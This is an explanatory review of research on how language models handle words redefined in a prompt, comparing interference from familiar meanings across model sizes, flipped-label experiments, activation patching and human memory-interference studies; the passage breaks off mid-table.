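# Conflicting word meanings in context: how model size affects whether a language model adapts or breaks down

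## What it means to redefine a word in a prompt

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. People often want it to interpret a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. For example, "day" might exclude Sundays in a contract, "thread" might mean a running process in a programming manual, and "small" might mean big in a game. Giving a word, label or name a different meaning in the prompt from the one it had before is called remapping. Language models often adapt to the new meaning but sometimes fail badly, and studies conflict on whether larger models do better. In some experiments small models fail where large ones adapt, while in others the old meaning persists more strongly in the larger models, or size makes no difference.

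In one simple remapping prompt from Wang (2026), *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, a glossary for the document defines "doctor" as "forest". The prompt then asks for a word related to "doctor", based only on that glossary, and the model has to supply the next word. Wang calls the answer that fits the new meaning ("forest") the target and the competing answer that fits ordinary English ("hospital") the distractor. The preference for "hospital" that the model learned in training is its prior, and a model that answers "forest" has overridden it.

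A model needs to do more than answer "forest" to handle the redefinition correctly. The definition applies only within one document, and elsewhere a doctor is still a physician. A model that had lost the link between doctors and hospitals could still answer "forest", but it couldn't help a user who then set the glossary aside and asked where to find a doctor on a Sunday. The model also needs the ordinary meaning of "forest" throughout, because the definition relies on it. Wang therefore requires only that the familiar association stay available without pulling the answer away from "forest" where the definition applies.

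### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this task as deceptively simple. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to reduce the penalty for wrong predictions. A model's size usually means its parameter count, which is the number of these weights. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so any effect the glossary in the prompt has on the model's behaviour occurs without changing them. This kind of change in behaviour is called in-context learning.

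Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage "doctor" has the same vector in every prompt. Each of the model's layers then adds to this vector in turn. The running total at each position in the text is called the residual stream.

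Attention heads and feed-forward blocks do the adding. Attention heads gather information from the current position and earlier ones. Each head gives every available position a weight, and the weights sum to one, so more weight on one position leaves less for the rest. Attention is how "forest" in the glossary line can influence the end of the prompt. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, and some researchers liken them to a memory in which a pattern in the input triggers stored content.

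Beckmann and Queloz explain how a vector can carry a meaning. Researchers have found that some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to recognisable things, and they call such a direction a feature. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature becomes active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and at photographs of it. Model size might matter to remapping partly because it affects how many such directions a model can keep apart.

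At the last position, the model turns the total into one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. Since every component only adds to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues can split the final logits into a sum of contributions, one from each component and one from the original vector. Meanings can therefore compete numerically. Some components can raise the logit of "hospital" while others raise that of "forest", and the summed contributions determine which token is more probable.

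Wang measures the outcome as a margin:

S = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

When both answers are one token long, the softmax divisor cancels, so S is the difference between their logits. For longer answers, S is the difference between the summed log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. With natural logarithms, S is measured in nats. When S is zero, the two answers are equally probable. At one nat the target is about 2.7 times as probable as the distractor, and at three nats it is about 20 times as probable. When S is negative, the distractor, which matches the old meaning, is more probable.

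A model's parameter count is only a rough proxy for its capacity, meaning the resources it has for keeping associations apart. Many companies do not publish their models' sizes, so researchers work from estimates. Some models send each token through only part of their weights (a "mixture of experts"), and Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, note that total counts overstate the effective capacity of such models. Models of different sizes usually differ in their training too. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters have the same training data.

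### Three conflicts that look alike

"New meaning against old" covers at least three experimental situations, and arguments about size tend to run them together.

In the doctor prompt, the meaning of "doctor" that the model learned from all its training data conflicts with a new definition given in a single explicit sentence. Wang stresses that this sentence is a stipulation. When evidence is uncertain, it can be sensible to let the prior keep some influence. But a glossary entry settles what "doctor" means in the document, so a model that blends the definition with the prior is treating a rule as uncertain evidence.

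In other experiments, the prompt states no rule, and the model must infer the new meaning from many examples that conflict with the one it learned in training. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) tests this by giving models labelled sentences and then a new sentence to label. In the flipped version, every glowing film review is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive", usually with 16 examples of each. Some reluctance to adopt the new meaning is easier to defend here than when a rule is stated, at least when only some of the labels are wrong, because a person who found three mislabelled reviews in a stack of thirty would reasonably blame a careless annotator. Failure is also harder to interpret, because the model may not have worked out the new mapping, or may have worked it out and still favoured the old one.

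The remaining conflict is between several meanings assigned in the same prompt. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates that assigned each key a series of values, then asked for the current value of each key. In their short illustration, the key "visual art" takes the values Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and finally seascape, with updates to "tools" and "landform" scattered in between. The full experiments used up to 46 keys and 400 updates per key. Pollock and seascape both fit "visual art", so training gives the model no strong reason to prefer either. The competing values are all in the prompt, and their order determines which one is correct.

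A larger model might do better at one of these and worse at another. Lu and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have stronger priors, which should make flipped labels harder for them. Larger models may also be better at picking up a pattern from examples, which would make flipped labels easier. With a stream of updates, performance depends heavily on keeping dozens of similar assignments apart and hardly at all on the strength of the prior.

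### Interference in human memory

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1890s. MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, credits the first experiments to John Bergström, who in 1893 timed people sorting 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each. He then moved the piles around and had them sort the deck again. The second sort took considerably longer, and people kept reaching for the old locations. The delay nearly disappeared when the second deck had different words or pictures, so fatigue was not the cause. The general name for this effect is interference, which is the loss of accuracy (or, in a language model, of probability) that a competing association causes.

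The standard laboratory version is the AB-AC paired-associate task. A person learns a list of word pairs, such as *table–river*, and then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as *table–candle*. A is the shared cue, and B and C are its two partners. The experimenter later shows the cue and asks for one of the partners.

Proactive interference occurs when an earlier association impairs recall of a later one, as when having learned B makes it harder to recall C, the later partner. Retroactive interference is the reverse, where learning C makes it harder to recall B. Chattaraj and Raj applied almost the same design to language models. They showed each model one stream of assignments and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key, so that they could compare the two kinds of interference on identical text. The doctor prompt also has the proactive form,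 but the earlier association is in the model's weights and only the later one is in the prompt.

Psychologists soon asked whether people who fail to produce an older association still have it. Arthur Melton and Jean Irwin found in 1940 that the more their subjects practised a second list, the worse they remembered the first. Yet the subjects also gave second-list answers by mistake less often. If the two answers merely competed, more practice on the second list should have made these mistakes more frequent, so Melton and Irwin concluded that people were also unlearning the first list. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood asked for both answers at once, so that neither had to be suppressed, and recall of the first-list answers still fell as practice on the second list went on. Since either competition or unlearning can produce a wrong answer, we can't tell from the wrong answer alone which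 occurred.

Memory research offers good experimental designs and useful vocabulary for studying language models, but it doesn't guarantee that a word's established meaning will interfere with a new one. In 1960, Underwood and Leo Postman expected people to forget lists of common three-letter words faster than lists of meaningless letter groups, because the words bring old associations. People forgot both at the same rate. Wixted (2004), who reviews this result in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, argues that AB-AC experiments may mainly explain forgetting in laboratories, and that everyday forgetting happens because recent memories are disrupted before they stabilise.

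The clearest human case of an established meaning interfering with a task involves no new learning. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, had 100 students name colours aloud. Naming 100 solid squares of colour took 63.3 seconds on average. Naming the ink colours of conflicting colour words ("red" in blue ink, where the right answer is "blue") took 110.3 seconds, 74 percent longer. Reading the words aloud took only 2.3 seconds longer in conflicting ink than in black. Reading, the more practised habit, interferes with naming colours, and MacLeod observes in *The Stroop Effect* that people told to ignore the word cannot do so.

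Stroop's students mostly got the colours right and corrected most of their mistakes as they went, but the conflict slowed them down. Wang adapts this method by measuring a margin in nats instead of response time. A neutral word in place of "doctor" provides the baseline, as plain coloured squares did for Stroop. Wang borrows only the method and does not assume that anything like human perception happens inside the model.

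### Changed weights and unchanged weights

Interference within a prompt is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of a learned ability when further training changes the weights that supported it. If a developer trained a model further on thousands of documents in which "doctor" means forest, the model might no longer connect doctors with hospitals in any prompt, and only more training or a saved copy of the old weights would restore the connection. The glossary prompt doesn't change the weights, so the ordinary meaning returns in full if the user deletes the glossary.

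Chattaraj and Raj make the same distinction between competition inside a single prompt and the loss of knowledge through training. This distinction affects which explanations are plausible. When a model fails to report the first value of "visual art", that value is still in its input, a few thousand tokens back. The model has not unlearned it in Melton and Irwin's sense, although the internal vectors for different assignments may overlap so much that the model cannot recover the right one. The distinction also limits how far findings on continual learning, the training of a model on one task after another, apply here. Even if larger models forget less under further training, they may not be better at handling a glossary.

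### What counts as failure

Reports that a model "fails" at remapping can describe quite different behaviour. Four outcomes are worth keeping apart:

- The old meaning wins. The model answers "hospital", or goes on calling good reviews "positive" after 32 examples to the contrary. Lu and colleagues found roughly this in small models, whose answers hardly moved as the share of flipped labels rose.
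- Answers fall to chance. With every label flipped, the GPT-3 models that Lu and colleagues tested scored about what guessing would give. The examples had cancelled the old meaning without putting the new one in its place.
- The model returns an outdated value. Asked for the current entry under "visual art", it gives Pollock. Wang and Sun found that errors in their task came mainly from such overwritten values.
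- The right answer wins by a smaller margin. For the doctor prompt, one of Google's small models, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, favoured "forest" over "hospital" by 8.03 nats, against an average of 16.64 when a neutral word took the place of "doctor".

An accuracy score would miss the last of these. At 8.03 nats, "forest" is still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so taking the model's most probable word gives the correct answer every time. This shouldn't be called a breakdown, a term better kept for performance that drops to chance or near zero. But the margin has shrunk, and a longer or messier prompt might eliminate it.

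Accuracy can mislead in the flipped-label test too, because Lu and colleagues did not flip the correct answers for the test sentences. A model that follows the reversed examples perfectly therefore scores 0 percent, and a high score means that the model kept the old meaning. A score of 50 percent could come from a model that guesses on every sentence, or from one that follows the new mapping on half of them and the old mapping on the other half.

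These distinctions make the dispute about size testable. Experiments can determine which of the four outcomes depend on model size, and in which of the three conflicts.

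## How a familiar meaning interferes with a single new definition

An effect of model size is easiest to isolate when a single sentence redefines a familiar word, because poor evidence can't explain why a model still leans towards the old meaning. But a weak result could also occur because some models are bad at following definitions of any word. To measure how much of the problem comes from the old meaning, an experimenter has to give the same definition to a word that has almost no meaning of its own.

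### A control for the old meaning

Wang does this with 176 items, each with a familiar word, a target and a distractor. They come in four families:

- Antonyms (80 items). "Small" means "big", and the distractor is "tiny".
- Arbitrary pairs (36 items). "Doctor" means "forest", and the distractor is "hospital".
- Words with a second established sense (30 items). "Jaguar" means "car", and the distractor is "animal".
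- Technical definitions (30 items). "Thread" means "process", and the distractor is "sewing".

Every item appears in four kinds of prompt: the rule of a game, a glossary entry, a convention in a technical document, and a definition that applies to only one passage. Each model therefore gets 704 prompts. The antonym prompts ask for a synonym of the redefined word, and the others ask for a related word.

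Wang then writes neutral versions of each prompt. A bland word such as "class" or "record" takes the place of "doctor" in both the definition and the question, while "forest" and "hospital" stay as they were. A model may find "hospital" a likelier word than "forest" for reasons that have nothing to do with doctors. That preference is present in both versions, so most of it should drop out when Wang compares their values of S, the margin by which the target leads the distractor:

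interference = S(neutral) − S(conflict)

S(neutral) is an average over six neutral words, since any single one might have stray associations.

For the doctor prompt in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the interference is 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61 nats. The familiar word cuts the odds in favour of "forest" by a factor of roughly 5,500, from about 17 million to one to about 3,000 to one. This interference is severe but not a breakdown, because the model still strongly favours the right answer. It exceeds the model's average of 6.33 nats on arbitrary pairs, which was higher than any other model's average on any family.

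A positive interference score does not show which answer wins. A loss of 2 nats, roughly typical of these models, divides the target's odds by about seven. A loss of that size leaves the target ahead if it led by 8 nats, but puts the distractor ahead if the target led by only 1.

### Which words interfere most

The experiment covers 11 model settings from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Mistral and OLMo families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. All have open weights, so anyone can download them and read the exact probabilities. Most appear twice, once as a base model trained only to predict text, and once after instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. Wang labels the tuned versions "IT".

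Average interference was positive in all 11 settings, ranging from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-IT to 2.71 nats in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The familiar word reduced the margin on 95 percent of prompts in OLMo-1B but on only 61 percent in Gemma-2-9B-IT, where it made no difference or helped on the rest.

Arbitrary pairs produced the most interference, at 3.97 nats. Words with a second sense averaged 2.66 and technical definitions 2.54. Antonyms produced the least, at 1.16, which is surprising because "small means big" looks most like Stroop's colour words. The low figure may be partly because only the antonym prompts ask for a synonym. Opposites also often appear together in ordinary text, so "small" may raise the probability of both "big" and "tiny", though this is a guess.

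The penalty also depended on framing. It was 3.15 nats when the redefinitions were presented as rules of a game and 1.75 nats when the same redefinitions appeared in a technical document. Someone who used experiments with games to draw conclusions about glossaries would therefore overestimate the problem.

To test whether stronger priors cause more interference, Wang also asked each model for a word related to "doctor" without giving a definition. The strength of the prior is log P(distractor) − log P(target), where "hospital" is the distractor and "forest" is the target. Wang then fitted a regression to estimate how interference changes with the strength of the prior while other factors stay fixed. These factors included word frequency, the kind of prompt, the conflict family, the model family, model size and instruction tuning.

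Each extra nat of prior preference for the distractor was associated with 0.114 nats more interference (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15). The priors in the experiment spanned more than 20 nats, which implies a difference of roughly 2 nats of interference between the weakest and the strongest, about the same as the average effect. A more cautious analysis that allows for random differences between items and between models gives the same estimate but widens the interval to 0.01 to 0.21, so the relationship still appears to be positive, though its exact slope is uncertain.

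The slope is also well below one. If models had ignored the definitions, an extra nat of prior preference should have produced a drop closer to a full nat. This suggests that a definition removes most of the prior's influence and leaves about a tenth. The relationship does not hold for antonyms, where the slope was 0.026 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the other three families, the slope ranged from 0.150 to 0.202.

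### Size helps only the tuned models

The regression also includes model size, with a coefficient of −0.32. On a quick reading, this means that larger models show less interference. Instruction tuning has a coefficient of −0.74, so it appears to help as well.

The coefficient's sign is clear, but the effect of model size can't be calculated from it because Wang labels the size variable "log parameters (B)", with B for billions, and does not state the base of the logarithm. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters predicts a drop in interference of about 0.5 nats if the logarithm is natural, 0.2 if it is base 10, and 0.7 if it is base 2.

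The regression also gives each model family its own baseline, so the estimate for size has to come from families with models of more than one size. Only Qwen and Gemma qualify. Thousands of prompts go into the calculation, but the comparisons between sizes number just four, and they disagree:

| Models compared | Smaller model | Larger model | Change in interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, 1.5B and 7B | 2.31 | 2.71 | +0.40 |
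| Gemma-2 base, 2B and 9B | 1.67 | 2.33 | +0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned, 1.5B and 7B | 2.58 | 1.72 | −0.86 |
| Gemma-2 instruction-tuned, 2B and 9B | 2.56 | 1.31 | −1.25 |

Interference rises with size in the base models and falls with size in the tuned ones. Tuning increased interference in the two smallest models (Gemma-2-2B went from 1.67 to 2.56) and reduced it in the larger ones. A regression with one term for size and one for tuning hides this pattern by averaging over it.

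One possible explanation is that larger base models have learned stronger associations, while tuning teaches models to treat a definition as an instruction, and larger models learn this better. The data fit this explanation, but two families are weak evidence for it. The regression also holds the strength of the prior fixed, so if larger models do have stronger priors, the −0.32 excludes any harm that size could do by strengthening the prior. Comparing models in nats is also imperfect, because a model with sharper probabilities throughout will show larger differences of every kind.

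Even in the tuned models, the improvement varies by family. The larger Gemma model did better in all four families. The larger Qwen model did much better on antonyms (from 1.69 to 0.42) and arbitrary pairs (from 4.72 to 2.40), but worse on words with a second sense (from 2.41 to 3.39) and slightly worse on technical definitions (from 2.54 to 2.73). Antonyms make up nearly half the items, so they strongly affect the overall mean.

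### Restoring the new meaning inside the model

The margins show that the old meaning interferes with the new one, but not where in the network this happens. To investigate where, Wang uses activation patching, which means copying a model's internal vectors from one run into another to see which of them change the answer.

The patching experiment uses only antonym items in the game-rule prompt. The conflict prompt declares that "small" means "big" in this game and asks for a synonym of "small". The neutral prompt has a word such as "item" in place of "small". The procedure then runs as follows:

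1. Wang runs the neutral prompt and saves the residual stream, the running total of vectors, at each position and layer.
2. Wang runs the conflict prompt and records the margin between the logits of "big" and "tiny", which is smaller than in the neutral run.
3. Wang runs the conflict prompt again, but at one layer overwrites the vectors at chosen positions with the saved ones.
4. The remaining layers carry on from the altered vectors, and Wang measures the margin at the end.

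Three positions matter. One is the word that the prompt redefines ("small" in the definition), another is the target in the definition ("big"), and the last is "small" again where the question repeats it. Recovery, R, is the share of the lost margin that the patch restores:

R = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_neutral − M_conflict)

Here M is the target's logit minus the distractor's. An R of 0 means the patch left M unchanged, and an R of 1 means it restored the full neutral margin. Values above 1 mean the patch overshot that margin, and negative values mean it moved M further away from it.

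When Wang patched all three positions together, R was between 0.92 and 1.06 in the five models tested, so the patch restored nearly all of the lost margin. Patching only the best pair of positions, "small" in the definition and "small" in the question, gave an R between 0.59 and 0.89 at the same layer.

That comparison slightly favors the three-position patch, because Wang chose the layer where that patch worked best. Choosing the layer using some items and testing on others gave the same ranking on average in all five models.

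Patching both occurrences of "small" helps, which is not very surprising. The prompts differ only at those two words, and replacing their vectors early in the network is nearly the same as retyping the prompt with a neutral word. The vector at "big" is more interesting because that word is in both prompts, so its vector differs between the runs only because of information carried over from the words before it.

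Wang therefore tried a donor swap. The two "small" positions still received vectors from the matching neutral prompt, but the "big" position received one from a different item, whose definition gave a different target. Recovery fell for every item tested.

In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the matching patch lowered the old answer's logit by 3.72 on average and raised the new answer's by 0.17, so the margin grew by 3.89. The donor vector lowered the old answer's logit even more, by 6.02, but the margin ended up about 2 below its unpatched value because the new answer's logit fell by 8.04. The other four models showed the same pattern, with the new answer's logit falling far more under the donor patch than under the matching one.

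Suppressing the old meaning was easy in these experiments, and even the wrong vectors did it. But lowering "tiny", the old meaning's answer, did not restore the new definition unless "big" kept its support. Too little suppression of the old meaning therefore does not seem to explain why a model fails to adopt a new one. An engineer who tried to improve a model's handling of glossaries by weakening familiar associations might get a model that favours neither answer.

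It is unclear how far this finding extends. Antonyms are the one family in which the strength of the prior did not predict interference, so the patching can't explain why stronger priors interfere more in other families. Wang also had to exclude items that showed no interference, since they have no lost margin to restore. All five models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether larger models protect the new meaning differently.

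### When later text undoes the definition

In Wang's prompts, the question comes straight after the definition. Contracts and manuals continue for pages after a definition, and the redefined word, or the word it now stands for, is likely to appear again. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested the effect of a single sentence placed between the definition and the question. They paired 30 common words in both directions, for 870 ordered pairs, and tested them all on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

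In one example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", then gives an incomplete sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. The researchers measure the probability that each of the two words comes next. Averaged over all the word pairs, the definition alone raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the ordinary completion (here "mouse") from 18 to 2 percent.

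Then they added a sentence between the definition and the question, without explaining it. For the pairs that define "mouse" as "letter", the question is about posting something in a stamped envelope, so the definition favours "mouse".

| Definition | Added sentence | What happened to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Almost no change |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | Flipped from "letter" back to "mouse" |
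| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | Flipped from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" lost probability but stayed ahead |

So one later sentence could preserve, weaken or reverse the effect of an explicit definition. Without a definition in the prompt, the same sentences barely changed the probabilities; one shifted the probability of the ordinary answer by about 5 percentage points. Goworek and Dubossarsky take this as a sign that models treat a redefinition as evidence open to revision, and that the outcome depends on how the later usage relates to the redefinition.

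In every row of the table, the word that ends up ahead is the one in the added sentence, so the results may partly reflect repetition rather than a change in meaning. Language models are known to favour words that have recently appeared, and this may decide between two words that a definition has made plausible. Repetition can't fully explain the results, because repeating "mouse" in the last row lowers its probability. But Goworek and Dubossarsky accept that their data can't separate a change in the word's meaning from effects of this kind.

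It is also debatable whether the reversals are mistakes. The instruction tells the model how to read "letter", but doesn't ask it to write "letter" when referring to a mouse, so completing the cat sentence with "mouse" doesn't violate the instruction. The researchers tried four alternative wordings on 56 pairs, and one even told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. The pattern was broadly the same. This suggests that the probabilities partly reflect a loose association between the two words, and that the model was not applying the definition strictly.

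The practical warning holds despite these doubts, because the model's answer to the same question changed depending on a sentence that no one had marked as relevant. The experiment doesn't show how model size affects this, because it tested only one model. Its 870 pairs also reuse the same 30 words, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 870 independent tests.

### When the old meaning wins outright

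Studies of commercial models mostly count right and wrong answers and do not measure margins, so they can miss the kind of interference Wang found. They do detect cases where the old meaning completely overrides the new one.

Digital logic is a good place to look for this interference, because an operator's meaning is exact and exam questions often change it. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short problems, some of which redefine an operator or a logic gate. Others omit a necessary detail or contain a contradiction, and the right response to those is to point out the flaw.

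| Model | All 30 problems | Redefined operators and gates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.0% | 71.4% |

In one problem, the model has to simplify AB + A′B, where the plus sign means "or" and A′ means "not A". AB normally means "A and B", so the expression would reduce to B. But the prompt defines AB as A + B, which turns the expression into "A or B or not A or B", and that is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, the result under the normal meaning, while Claude applied the new definition.

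Claude failed on another problem, in which the prompt describes a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, as an ordinary AND gate does. Claude rejected the description and used the standard NAND table, while ChatGPT followed the prompt. Thota and colleagues count Claude's answer as an error only if the marking scheme requires the model to follow the prompt's definition. Claude's hesitation is reasonable, because someone who reads that a NAND gate works like an AND gate may well assume it's a mistake. The doctor glossary is much less likely to be read that way because it is explicitly labeled as a glossary.

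These results support only weak conclusions. The percentages for redefined operators correspond to six, six and five right answers out of seven, so Gemini got only one fewer right than the others. In the paper's table, ChatGPT did slightly worse on ambiguous hardware terms (83.3 percent) than on redefined operators, and the other two models did equally badly on redefined operators and problems with missing information. This contradicts the claim by Thota and colleagues that redefined operators were the hardest category for all three models. The problems were not also tested with the same rules attached to unfamiliar symbols, so some of the errors may come from the algebra. Since the three companies do not publish the sizes of these models, the results can't show whether size helped.

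In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) ran a much larger test of current models, using 1,244 human-written questions in which the prompt states a new meaning for a word. The questions come from a collection of tasks known because larger models did worse on some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0 percent.

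When Wu and Xiao deleted the definitions, the two GPT models went back to the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time. This is close to ideal, since they use the new meaning where the prompt defines it and the usual one elsewhere. The DeepSeek result shows that not all models of late 2026 have solved the problem. The GPT models' near-perfect accuracy also doesn't show how much margin they lose.

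For the GPT models, the familiar meaning causes more errors when the definition is absent from the prompt. Wu and Xiao invented a private vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions about it without supplying the definitions. GPT-6-astra got 36.5 percent of the questions wrong when the vocabulary gave a common word a new meaning, 12.7 percent when the word was invented, and 4.2 percent when the word had its usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash's error rates followed the same order, at 44.2, 25.3 and 14.8 percent. The invented words serve a similar purpose to Wang's neutral ones. The model has no definition for the redefined words or the invented ones, but an invented word has no established meaning to mislead it.

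Supplying the real definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 69.9 to 96.6 percent on the full set of these questions. Having the model first write its own explanation of the term barely helped. This corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong, because the model mostly wrote down the meaning that had misled it.

Asking repeatedly didn't expose the errors either. DeepSeek repeated 93 of its 229 wrong answers on these questions in all ten further attempts. On redefined common words, the model's stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance.

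Real documents are harder still. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. A later clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer when asked whether that clause covers a similar name that isn't on the list, and answered correctly once it was given the definition. Across their contract questions, though, adding the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Many systems also show a model only a few passages found by searching a long document, and in Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time.

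## Flipped-label tests of whether larger models override old meanings

Where a glossary states its rule, a flipped-label test leaves the model to infer it from examples such as these:

- "A joyful, moving film" → negative
- "Two hours of my life wasted" → positive
- "The whole cast is superb" → negative
- "A charming comedy" → ?

A model that follows the examples completes the last line with "negative". One that writes "positive" may have missed the pattern, or may have detected it and still used the ordinary meaning.

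### The claim that override appears with size

The claim that models become able to override a label's meaning as they get larger comes from *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, by Jerry Wei, Yifeng Lu and colleagues. They ran the flipped-label test on five model families and six tasks, such as judging film reviews and spotting hate speech. GPT-3 ranged from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and PaLM from 8 to 540 billion. The third family, Flan-PaLM, is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the other two, InstructGPT and Codex, so the researchers had to assume which models were larger.

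The test sentences keep their original answers, so a model that follows the flipped labels scores low. A model that scores 90.3 percent with ordinary labels would score 9.7 percent if it reversed every answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, about five-sixths of the way to a perfect reversal. In a summary on Google's research blog, Jerry Wei and Denny Zhou attribute the same fall to code-davinci-002, a Codex model. The discrepancy matters little to the argument, since each was the largest model of its family in the researchers' ordering.

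PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent. The accuracy of smaller models fell only slightly and rarely dipped below 50 percent, even with every label flipped. Wei, Lu and colleagues therefore concluded that the ability to override old meanings emerges with scale.

GPT-3 fits this conclusion poorly. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle PaLM model, yet its accuracy with flipped labels fell to chance but never clearly below it. Wei, Lu and colleagues count every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behave alike. This makes the claim partly circular, since models are then classed as large or small by how they behave. The largest GPT-3 model also did no better than guessing on two of the tasks when the labels were correct, and on those tasks a score of 50 percent with flipped labels can't show whether it overrode old meanings.

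The task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones was also an exception, but in the other direction, because accuracy fell in every model, including the smallest. Wei, Lu and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps models have weaker expectations about which sentences are "subjective" than about which reviews are "positive", so the examples had less to override.

### Labels with no old meaning

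Wei, Lu and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, to find out whether a model has missed the pattern or is still relying on the old meaning. The model still has to learn which sentences go with which label, but the labels have no familiar meaning that conflicts with the correct answer. They serve the same purpose as Wang's neutral words.

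Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones without the familiar labels. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. The two smaller Codex models also performed at chance on that task and on hate speech, while the largest scored over 80 percent on both. These small models would have failed with flipped labels however weak their priors were, because they hadn't learned the mapping from inputs to labels.

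InstructGPT's middle-sized text-curie-001 failed for a different reason. It could learn to sort film reviews, but the labels' old meanings got in the way. It sorted the reviews into "foo" and "bar" with 94 percent accuracy, but followed the examples 74 percentage points less often when the labels were "positive" and "negative" swapped. The gap between unrelated and flipped labels was generally widest in medium-sized models. The smallest models often couldn't learn either mapping, and the largest could follow both fairly well.

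Wei, Lu and colleagues also remapped the words inside the sentences. Within each prompt, they swapped a growing share of the vocabulary for other randomly chosen words and kept "foo" and "bar" as labels. Small models generally fell to chance once a quarter to a half of the words had changed. Large models usually stayed above chance until the share reached three quarters or more, but with every word swapped, even they did no better than chance on almost every task.

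The wording around the examples also affected small models more. When the prompt introduced each example with "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of "Input" and "Output", the smallest Codex model got worse at learning unrelated labels, while the change hardly affected the largest. So a small model may do badly partly because the prompt's wording suggests the ordinary task.

### An override rate that can only be zero

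Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran a similar test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task. The definition is:

override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

For a good review, the true label is "positive" and the flipped label is "negative", so no single answer can match both. Any model, whatever its size, would score zero whether it followed the flipped examples, ignored them, or answered at random, so the result can't show that small models are unable to override a label's meaning.

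The same paper's accuracies are more useful. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 percent with eight correctly labelled examples. With eight flipped examples, its answers matched the true label 47.4 percent of the time and the flipped label 52.6 percent. This is about chance, as with GPT-3. A model that kept using the old meaning would still have matched the true label about 92 percent of the time.

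Also in the appendix, the base version of the same Llama model scored 37.4 percent on SST-2 with flipped examples, so it gave the flipped label on 62.6 percent of the reviews. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, it gave the flipped label 58.9 percent of the time. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore partly overrode the old meanings, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. The base model followed the flipped labels more often than the tuned one on both datasets. This agrees with Wei, Lu and colleagues, who found that PaLM's accuracy could fall well below chance but Flan-PaLM's could not.

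Krishna Kumar's prompts also made the task harder than those of Wei, Lu and colleagues. They contained at most eight examples in total, whereas Wei, Lu and colleagues normally used 32 for a task with two labels. Each prompt also began by telling the model to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", which supports the ordinary meaning that the flipped examples contradict. The tuned Llama's accuracy on SST-2 was 86.6, 76.4, 68.6 and 47.4 percent with one, two, four and eight flipped examples, so it was still falling at the largest number tested. Models do seem to need a lot of evidence to adopt flipped labels. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), reversing the labels for financial news took substantially more examples than getting a model to adopt a persona.

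Krishna Kumar compared three sizes of instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy with eight correct examples and the second is accuracy with eight flipped ones. A larger drop means the model moved further towards the new meaning.

| Task | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
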